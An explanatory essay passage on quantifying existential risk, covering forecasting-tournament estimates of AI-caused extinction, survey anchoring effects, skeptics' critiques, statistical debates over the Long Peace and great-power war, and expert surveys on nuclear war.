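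All this applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. At the 1 in 10 standard, the same formula excludes only yearly extinction risks above about 2.8%, which would add up to 94% over a century. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the record about the risk from nuclear weapons, and even less about the risk from advanced AI.

It does constrain claims about natural dangers that modern life makes worse. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must explain how modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, as dangerous as it used to be.

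Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues distinguish risks that have a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, from risks that don't. Analysts can calculate an American's yearly chance of dying in a flood, 1 in 8 million, by counting past deaths, but there are no past wars with a nuclear-armed North Korea to count.

### How the 2022 forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

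Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing changes and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did no better than extending the trend.

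Both groups underestimated how well AI would perform. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI's actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
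| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Based on this result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now put 79% of their trust in the experts' view of AI progress.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also made the larger error in forecasting the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, which stayed much higher than either group predicted. They may expect more from new technology in general, which would explain both these errors and their better forecasts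 on AI.

Accuracy on these questions also doesn't show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero. Karger had expected an unclear result, and had explained why to Rodriguez and Harris a year earlier. Participants who disagreed strongly about 2100 had made similar forecasts for the next few years, partly because the early part of an exponential curve looks almost flat. Also, a question about the cost of training an AI model has little bearing on how governments will respond to AI in 2070.

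The follow-up project, with 22 participants who strongly disagreed with each other, had the same difficulty. The participants expected that even the most informative question due for an answer by 2030 would close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the two sides.

Waiting until 2100 will not show which group was right either, as Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. The AI experts' 3% for extinction by AI implies a 97% chance of avoiding it, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies 99.62%. Someone who began evenly split between the two groups and survived to 2100 should then give only a 50.7% chance that the superforecasters were right.

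Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years and usually had plenty of precedents. Their skill may not carry over to a danger that is decades away and has never happened. Karger and colleagues accept that even good forecasters have a limited ability to predict such events.

### What the medians hide

The 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 gave a median answer of 0.38%, but they disagreed widely. Leaving aside answers of exactly zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' answers varied less, but apart from two much lower ones, they still ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty.

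Because the estimates vary so widely, the choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose nine people say 0.1% and a tenth person says 50%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 5.1%. In the tournament data, converting each participant's AI extinction estimate to a yearly risk and dropping the zeros gives a median of about 0.013% and a mean of 0.12%. The mean is about nine times the median, which is a slightly larger gap than the one between the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters. The mean is the better guide for someone who thinks every participant is equally likely to be right, but a few very high answers can dominate it.

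The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Karger suspects that this pattern comes from a general belief about how fragile the world is. If so, an expert's estimate for AI partly reflects an outlook that no fact about AI would change. The spread in estimates may then matter more than it would if each person had weighed the evidence on each danger separately.

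Karger and colleagues also doubt that participants weighed evidence neutrally. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades.

### Wording and anchors

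In a survey of the public, the organizers asked 912 college graduates for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' and superforecasters' figures.

The organizers then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They also asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from all causes fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first medians.

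The low figures aren't necessarily more reliable. Tournament participants put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's new figure for all causes combined. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the organizers removed the least likely events from the list, several people picked the lowest probability that remained. They may have chosen a number simply to express "very unlikely."

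Informed people can have the same trouble. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at around 15%.

As of that conversation, in September 2024, the organizers had not tried the second wording on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to thinking about probabilities, so the effect would probably be smaller, but even a hundredth of the public's shift would cut an estimate by a factor of several thousand.

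The tournament itself may have anchored participants' estimates. Its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 6% at the start and 3% at the end. Superforecasters had the same material and still finished at 0.38%, so the list alone cannot explain the experts' estimates.

### Who took part

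About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has promoted concern about existential risk for years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

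Selection could also bias the estimates the other way. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts declined to take part because they preferred to work on reducing the dangers. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecaster group may have lost some of its strongest skeptics.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament whom Alexander quotes, met nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. He felt the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% and lowered it only to 20–25% after reading the results.

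Estimates can vary widely depending on who makes them. Astral Codex Ten compares the superforecasters' 9% estimate for a global catastrophe by 2100 with the 30% that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave that summer on a very similar question. Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk, as the guests at the 2026 summit did.

### The skeptics' case

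Critics of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics argue that extinction would require too many unlikely things to happen at once. A disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 7,000 people alive. The deadliest strain of Ebola kills about 90% of those it infects, and the Black Death, which killed up to half of Europe's population, did not end civilization there. An extinction-level disease would also have to spread in every climate and overcome every country's quarantine and medicine. Its makers would have to want everyone dead, and would struggle to test it in secret.

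These points count heavily against literal extinction but less against Ord's figure, which also includes a permanent collapse that leaves many people alive. Even so, it is hard to derive 1 in 30 from them.

The same critics pointed out that AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much, from the 1950s through the commercial "expert systems" of the 1980s. That objection is weaker now, because forecasters in 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Progress on mathematics problems does not show whether very capable AI would turn on people or escape their control.

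David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized the arithmetic of risk reduction, raises a different difficulty in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it has enormous value, because so many future generations are at stake. Thorstad shows that the first belief undermines the second. If the risk is r in every century, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − r)/r. Halving the risk in this century alone has the following effect:

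- At 20% per century, the expected number rises from 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.
- At 2% per century, it rises from 0.98/0.02 = 49 to 0.99/0.02 = 49.5.

The gain is half a century in both cases. Much larger gains require what Thorstad and others call a time of perils, a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries survived from 800 to 900, a gain 200 times as large. Thorstad considers the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk, such as the settlement of other planets, too weak.

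The argument is compatible with a 20% risk this century, but it means that anyone who cites a high figure to justify sacrifices for the distant future must explain why the danger will soon pass. People who care mainly about those now alive need no such explanation, because cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would save 800 million lives in expectation.

Thorstad thinks the headline estimates are far too high, and in 2021 put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. Carlsmith's original figure for the same period was 5%, which is 250,000 times as high.

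### Whether policy should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should set these estimates aside. A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, as when physicists calculate the path of an asteroid. Neither is available for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and nobody can measure their skill at predicting events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should be able to justify restrictions to people who disagree, and that a guess is not enough justification, even when it is stated as a precise number. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

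Karger replies, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that officials rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. A legislature that holds hearings on AI and extinction already assumes that the risk is big enough to matter. Stating the number lets others say where they disagree and lets researchers track how opinion changes, as economists have done with inflation forecasts since the 1960s. Every method of estimating the risk has limitations. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* covers several besides polling, including fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that would have to occur first.

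Decisions about extinction risk depend on probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a halt to advanced AI would halve the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100, but would add 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk from other causes. (Both effects are invented.) The halt would lower total extinction risk only if the risk from AI without a halt were above 1%. A government that rejects the halt because it would raise total risk is implicitly assuming that the risk from AI is below 1%.

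The halt removes a net 1 percentage point of risk with the AI experts' 3%, but adds about 0.3 points with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger recommends running a calculation with both groups' figures like this. If the answer is the same, their dispute doesn't matter for that decision. Here the answers differ, so anyone arguing for or against such a halt would have to defend a view on whether the risk is above or below 1%, which the tournament cannot settle.

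## How likely a war between great powers is

Unlike human extinction, war between great powers has happened many times, so forecasters can start from the historical rate. There have been about two such wars per century over the past five centuries, or a hazard rate of 2% a year. The researcher Stephen Clare projects that rate forward in *Great power conflict*, a profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. If the rate held, the chance of at least one great-power war in the next 80 years would be 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%.

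This assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The main reason to doubt these assumptions is the period since the Second World War. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, but no great powers have fought a war directly against each other since then. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the postwar period the "Long Peace".

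Clare counts from 1945 and does not treat the Korean War as a great-power war. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of no great-power war in the 77 years to 2022 would be 0.98^77, or 21%. The peace could therefore be luck, but 21% is low enough to make one wonder whether war has become less likely.

### The case for constant risk

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war is as likely as it ever was. He measured clashes per "politically relevant" pair of states per year. Simply counting wars can mislead, because there are far more states than there were in 1816, and most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have no realistic prospect of fighting. A pair is more relevant if the two states share a border or one of them is a great power, and less relevant the farther apart they are. He counted only clashes in which both sides used force, to leave out trivial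 incidents.

He then ran a change-point analysis, which identifies years when the level of a series shifts by more than chance would explain. The typical rate of conflict during the Cold War was higher than in any other period since the early nineteenth century, apart from the world wars. It dropped when the Cold War ended, but only to about the level of the late 1800s. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that Braumoeller found no other decline in two centuries in how often wars start or how deadly they are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had hoped the data would support the optimists.

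His results cover conflict between states of all kinds. At 50 wars a century, two great-power wars are only 4% of the total, so they could have become much rarer without visibly changing the overall rate.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset looked at large wars instead and found no sign that they had become less likely over 200 years. His data covered the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which Braumoeller also used. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

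| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To test whether the drop in large wars after 1940 could be chance, Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. Of these histories, 62% contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. War sizes vary so much that long periods with few large wars are normal.

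But that 62% is the chance of such a peace at any point in the 181 years. The chance is lower for a particular 64-year period. With 24 large wars in 181 years, one would expect 8.5 in 64 years, and if wars arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. This lower figure is right only if there was a reason to pick the postwar period before seeing how peaceful it would be.

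*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, suggests that the Long Peace is probably not a real trend. It compares believing in the trend to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. It also quotes a Victorian historian who thought war was dying out because, until the recent outbreak of hostilities, "we had remained at peace for nearly forty years". An even longer peace began in 1871 and lasted until 1914.

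University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) also quotes Clauset's estimate that the present peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. He extended the simulations into the future, assumed that real large wars would keep arriving once every 12.8 years, and calculated when the real record would become more peaceful than 95% of the simulated ones. Even with no large wars after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner.

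Constant risk is the default in this test and is rejected only on strong evidence, so failing to reject it does not show that the risk is constant. Clauset accepts that the risk may have fallen, but he thinks a dramatic fall would have shown up in the data.

### The case for a durable peace

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined. The scholar Azar Gat also thinks war has been declining for centuries, and points out that the nineteenth century had two long periods without great-power war. These periods make the present peace look like part of a trend, though both ended in war.

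Several statisticians have since found signs of a change that Braumoeller and Clauset missed. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) analyzed the same 95 wars but modeled the sizes of all of them instead of concentrating on the largest. It found that battle deaths most likely shifted downward in 1950, though Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the shift could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

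Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for breaks in the data without choosing dates in advance. Adding a break to a series always improves the fit, so change-point methods apply a penalty for each one. When they tested existing methods on artificial data with a single known break, most of the methods found breaks that were not there. They settled on one method with two different penalties, and trusted a break most when both versions found it.

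In the real data, they found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and less certain ones in the 1830s and 1994. The first two mark the beginning and end of an exceptionally violent period. A return to the pre-1910 level of violence after 1950 would produce the same pattern, so these breaks do not show that the world is safer now than in the nineteenth century.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure war. Stijn van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence that the risk of dying in battle fell from 1947 onward, but none when he used untransformed war sizes. Dividing deaths by world population nearly always shows a decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset objects that this implies a larger population in Canada should make a war in Yemen deadlier.

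He has a similar objection to counting wars per pair of states. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and 200 states make 19,900, so with a constant number of wars, the rate per pair would fall by 94%. Braumoeller's weighting by relevance reduces this problem because it gives most of the added pairs little weight.

The most serious challenge to the constant-risk view is that its database, Correlates of War, leaves out nineteenth-century wars. For most of the period, the database counted a country as a state only if Britain and France had diplomatic relations with it. It therefore has 23 states in 1816, while a list with looser criteria has 135. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, points out that the database lists no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, and shows China at peace until 1884, although the Opium Wars began decades earlier. These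 omissions make the nineteenth century look too peaceful and could hide a later decline in war.

Spagat and his coauthors used a newer database, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate there should have been about 82 in the next 61 years, but there were only 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size, with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, there should have been about 40, but there were 28. The chance of so few, again assuming no change in the rate, is about 3%.

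One analysis found no good evidence of a decline among the deadliest quarter of wars, but its test could easily have missed one. Even for all wars above the median size, the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall. It therefore seems likely that conventional wars overall have become less frequent, but we cannot tell from the record whether wars between great powers have.

### Combining the two views

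Clare estimated how much weight each view deserves using Bayes' rule, which adjusts a prior belief according to how well it predicted what happened. To set his prior, he tried to imagine how he would judge the arguments without knowing that 77 years of peace had followed 1945. He gave the constant-risk view 65% and the durable-peace view 35%, mainly because countries still compete without a world government above them.

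Next he needed a yearly risk for each view. Constant risk means 2%. For durable peace, he assumed that the risk had fallen by 80%, to 0.4%. The calculation is then:

- The chance of 77 years of peace is 0.98^77, or 21%, under constant risk and 0.996^77, or 73%, under durable peace.
- Multiplying by the priors gives 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137 for constant risk and 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257 for durable peace.
- Constant risk therefore keeps 0.137 / (0.137 + 0.257), or 35% of the weight, and durable peace gets 65%.
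- The chance of war in the next 77 years is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace. The weighted average is 0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27%, or 45%.

Updating the calculation to the end of 2026 lowers the result from 45% to 43%, because it adds four more years of peace and leaves four fewer years until 2100.

Clare tried two other priors, which give the second and third rows below. The remaining rows keep the 65% prior and change other assumptions.

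| Assumption | Weight on constant risk after 77 years | Chance of war before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clare's main case | 35% | 45% |
| Prior of 80% on constant risk | 53% | 55% |
| Prior of 40% on constant risk | 16% | 35% |
| Durable peace cuts the yearly risk by half, to 1% | 46% | 65% |
| Durable peace cuts the yearly risk by 95%, to 0.1% | 30% | 29% |
| Korea counts as a great-power war | 73% | 65% |

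The result depends more on how safe a durable peace is assumed to be than on the prior. The 80% cut is a guess, and other plausible guesses give results from 29% to 65%.

Whether the Korean War counts matters just as much. If China was already a great power in 1950, there has been one great-power war since 1945 instead of none. The chance of exactly one in 77 years is 33% at a yearly risk of 2%, but only 23% at 0.4%, so the record would favor the view that the risk has stayed constant. Counting from 1953 leaves Korea out, but any count that starts just after the most recent war will include no wars.

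The prior is also less independent than it looks, as Clare acknowledges. Scholars proposed many of the explanations for the Long Peace because they had seen it, so it is hard to judge them as if the peace had not happened.

### What might have kept the peace

Most explanations of why the risk may have fallen involve nuclear weapons, trade, international institutions or democracy. These explanations matter for the forecast because some of the causes could disappear.

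Nuclear deterrence is the most plausible explanation for peace between great powers. According to the political scientist Greg Cashman, most scholars of international relations think that two countries with nuclear weapons are far less likely to go to war with each other. Nuclear-armed countries still get into crises and smaller clashes. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025 they attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Neither is among today's three main great powers, but the fighting shows that nuclear states can launch serious attacks on each other and then stop.

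Deterrence can also fail by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an American spy plane flying near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the United States sent nuclear-armed fighters to protect it. The spy plane turned back before the fighters met. Incidents like this suggest that the risk of war during the Cold War was well above zero, and that luck as well as deterrence prevented one.

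Trade makes war more expensive, since countries generally stop trading when they fight. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cut the risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. They estimated that the growth of trade between the United States and China had reduced the chance of conflict between them by 27%.

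If trade reduced the risk of great-power war by the full 32%, the yearly risk would fall from 2% to 1.36%, and the chance of 77 years of peace would rise from 21% to 35%. A 32% reduction is still well short of the 80% reduction in Clare's calculation.

Trade may not make war less likely. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* applied an earlier statistical model of deadly disputes to actual wars. It found that economic ties made no difference to the risk of war, which agrees with several related studies. World trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

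Democracies have almost never fought each other, and the strength of the evidence for this surprised Clare. But this pattern cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy. Russia and China are not democracies today, so the pattern offers little reassurance about the most dangerous rivalries.

Shared membership in international organizations also seems to reduce disputes, though less than trade or democracy does. Braumoeller puts more weight on international orders, groups of states that accept common rules under the leadership of one or more great powers. He thinks these orders keep the peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. If so, the Western order can explain why France and Germany no longer fight, but not why the United States and Russia have avoided war.

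Spagat and his coauthors offer a historical explanation for a change around 1950. In the Korean War, North Korea tried to take the South by force, and then American-led forces tried to take the North. Both attempts failed with enormous losses. Each side learned that trying to overturn the other's position was very risky, and that a war could be kept limited. Their rivalry remained hostile but became more restrained. Such a lesson could fade as the people who learned it die.

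The political scientist Dan Reiter was more hopeful than Braumoeller about trade, democracy and institutions. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) noted that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He said the world had not gone so long without one since before Napoleon. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

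### Forecasts of the next war

Clare considers the rivalry between the United States and China the most worrying, partly because of a commitment problem. If China keeps growing faster, a deal that both countries find fair today may seem unfair to China in twenty years, and neither can credibly promise to keep to it. Taiwan is the most likely place for a dispute to turn violent, and competition over AI could worsen relations.

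The profile gives these forecasts from the first half of 2023, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine was about a year old:

| Event | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| War between any two of the ten biggest military spenders | By 2048 | 50% |
| World war with more than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 20% |
| War between the United States and China | Before 2035 | 17% |
| War between China and India | Before 2035 | 19% |
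| War between the United States and Russia, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | Before 2050 | 20% |

The first row covers more than great powers, since the top ten spenders include several middling powers. The forecast for the United States and China works out to about 1.6% a year, which is almost as high as the historical rate for all the great powers together.

In the profile, Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. His earlier calculation gives about 22% by that date. The higher figure reflects worsening relations between the great powers as well as the historical record. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety reviewed his original estimate of 45% and reached a lower combined estimate of 23.5% for this century. That is slightly below the 27% his calculation gives if durable peace is certain.

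A great-power war can grow out of a smaller one, as the First World War did, but most of these estimates treat it as a single event. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the path from a smaller war to a great-power war into four steps: a smaller war starts, great powers join on opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and they fail to contain it. With invented probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10% for these steps, the chance of a great-power war is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6%. With ten such flashpoints, all independent, the chance rises to about 6%. The paper also considers an indirect effect, in which repeated smaller wars make relations between the great powers more dangerous even if none of those wars escalates.

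The public is more pessimistic than most of these forecasts. In a Politico poll in February 2026, 46% of Americans, 43% of British and French people and 40% of Germans thought a world war was likely within five years. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* reports the poll but argues that the true chance is very small. It points out that in Ukraine and Iran only the attacking side has nuclear weapons, and it can do great damage without using them.

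The poll measures how many people are worried, so the American result does not mean there is a 46% chance of war. At the historical rate of 2% a year, the chance of any great-power war in five years is 9.6%, and only some of those wars would become world wars.

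## How a great-power war could end in extinction or lasting collapse

The Second World War, the deadliest war so far, killed about 3% of the people then alive. A war would have to be far deadlier to cause extinction or lasting collapse, and would almost certainly have to involve nuclear weapons or something worse. The survivors would then have to starve, die in a second disaster or never rebuild. There is less evidence about each successive step. Historians have two centuries of records on the size of wars, but nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and there has never been a nuclear winter or a worldwide collapse.

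### How large wars can get

Half of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 killed fewer than about 8,000 soldiers. Clare puts the average at 334,000 in 80,000 Hours' *Great power war*. A few enormous wars raise the average, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. The Second World War alone, with 16.6 million battle deaths, accounts for more than half of the total.

A power law is a simple formula for such a tail. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, give one with an exponent of 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. In practice this means that making a war ten times larger divides its probability by 10^0.53, or about 3.4. The ratio is the same everywhere on the scale, so a war with a billion battle deaths is 3.4 times rarer than one with 100 million. Since roughly half of all wars pass the 7,061 mark, the chance that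 a given war kills at least x soldiers is about:

0.5 × (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

The last column below assumes 50 wars in a century, which is close to the historical rate.

| Battle deaths | Chance for a given war | Chance of at least one in 50 wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 28 | 84% |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1 in 120 | 34% |
| 80 million (1% of humanity today) | 1 in 280 | 16% |
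| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 3,200 | 1.5% |

Braumoeller fitted his own power law in *Only the Dead* and got similar results. The Mershon Center reports that he estimated a 13% chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population. He found a chance of at least 1 in 3,300 that any given war would cause 8 billion battle deaths.

Wars become this large by escalating. Clauset and his coauthors compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in conflicts from 1946 to 2008, and found that a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Because these changes multiply, a war that kills 10,000 soldiers in its first year would kill a million in its third after two tenfold rises. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The evidence on wars between states is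 limited, covering only 97 year-to-year changes in 18 wars.

Braumoeller's explanation is that leaders hate to lose. Each decision to keep fighting may look reasonable and even reversible at the time, but together these decisions can lead to a catastrophe that nobody intended. If he is right, a future world war need not have an extraordinary cause.

### Extrapolating to extinction

Clare combined Braumoeller's power law with his own two views of how likely war is. The calculation covers the 77 years to 2100:

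- Braumoeller's model gives a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that a war kills 8 billion soldiers. Clare doubled this to 6 in 10,000, because wars kill civilians too and a smaller number of battle deaths could therefore mean extinction.
- If the risk of war is constant, a war starts every two years. That makes 38.5 wars, with a combined extinction risk of 2.3%.
- If the peace is durable, Clare assumed that wars start 80% less often and are half as likely to reach extinction. That makes 7.7 wars at 3 in 10,000 each, or 0.23%.
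- With 35% of the weight on constant risk and 65% on durable peace, the result is 0.35 × 2.3% + 0.65 × 0.23%, or about 1%.

The first step is the weakest, because it relies on a formula holding far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. An extinction-level war would cause almost 500 times as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The formula may not hold at that scale, since armies need a working economy behind them and leaders have strong incentives to stop before everyone is dead. The five Samotsvety forecasters who reviewed Clare's work put the risk of an extinction-level war this century at 0.1%, mainly because killing everyone through war seems so hard.

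The researcher Vasco Grilo thinks even that is far too high. From 1816 to 2014, the share of humanity that died in combat never exceeded 0.15% in a year. Grilo fitted about a hundred kinds of curve to the shares for the deadliest tenth of those years, and assumed that civilians made up half of all war deaths. The median of the 100 best fits gave a yearly chance of extinction of about 6 in 100 trillion. Clare's 1% works out to about 0.012% a year, or about two billion times higher.

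Nearly all of this gap comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo fitted an ordinary power law to the same years, he got 0.012% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. A generalized Pareto distribution, a related but more flexible curve that can have an upper limit, gave zero. Both curves matched the record almost perfectly. Grilo prefers the thinner tails because a power law sets no upper limit on deaths, whereas a war cannot kill more people than exist.

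Clauset objected that the largest events in any sample are the most subject to chance, so even a true power law will often appear to bend downward at the end. He also thought that Grilo's measure of fit was a poor test for such data, and that nobody should believe such estimates for wars far larger than any on record.

Clare accepted that a power law probably overstates the risk of the very largest wars. Grilo pointed out that Clare's estimate implies at least a 15% chance of extinction in any war that kills a tenth of humanity within a year. Clare thought this was high but perhaps not absurd, given how much more destructive weapons have become since 1945. He suggested that his estimate might be ten times too high, a serious error but far smaller than a factor of two billion.

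Grilo gets his figure by taking the median estimate, which ignores how high the highest estimates are. The power law implies an extinction risk of about 1.2% a century. If it has only a 1% chance of holding all the way to extinction, and the risk is otherwise zero, the overall risk is 0.012% a century, roughly 20 million times Grilo's figure. To get a figure as low as his, one would have to be almost certain that the power law fails. He has a stronger case that the record of past wars gives no positive reason to expect extinction.

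In his 80,000 Hours profile, Clare now calls 1.5% a century too high and puts the chance of an extinction-level war between 0.025% and 1%. He gets the lower figure by adding up the risks from different types of weapon instead of extrapolating from past wars. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at 0.01% over the next hundred years, a tenth of Ord's estimate. Clare guesses that half of that risk, or 0.005%, would come through a major war. He assumes the same figure for each of biological weapons, military AI, weapons not yet invented and conventional fighting, for a total of 0.025%.

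These inputs are also guesses, but starting from the weapons makes more sense because most wars in the historical record took place before anyone had a weapon that could destroy a city in seconds.

### The chance of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to reduce nuclear risk, asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. The median specialist said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%.

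The specialists disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The more worried pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons, the decline of arms control and fighting that involves nuclear powers. The less worried stressed that deterrence has worked since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would probably take a large attack on major cities.

The researchers also asked how likely certain events were before 2030, and how much each would change the forecast probability of a nuclear catastrophe. The table gives the median answers. A multiplier of 2 means the event would double that probability.

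| Event before 2030 | Specialists: chance | Specialists: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between the United States and Russia kills 500 | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO country kills 500 | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between the United States and China kills 500 | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
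| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills 500 | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| A country deliberately explodes a nuclear weapon, other than in a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |

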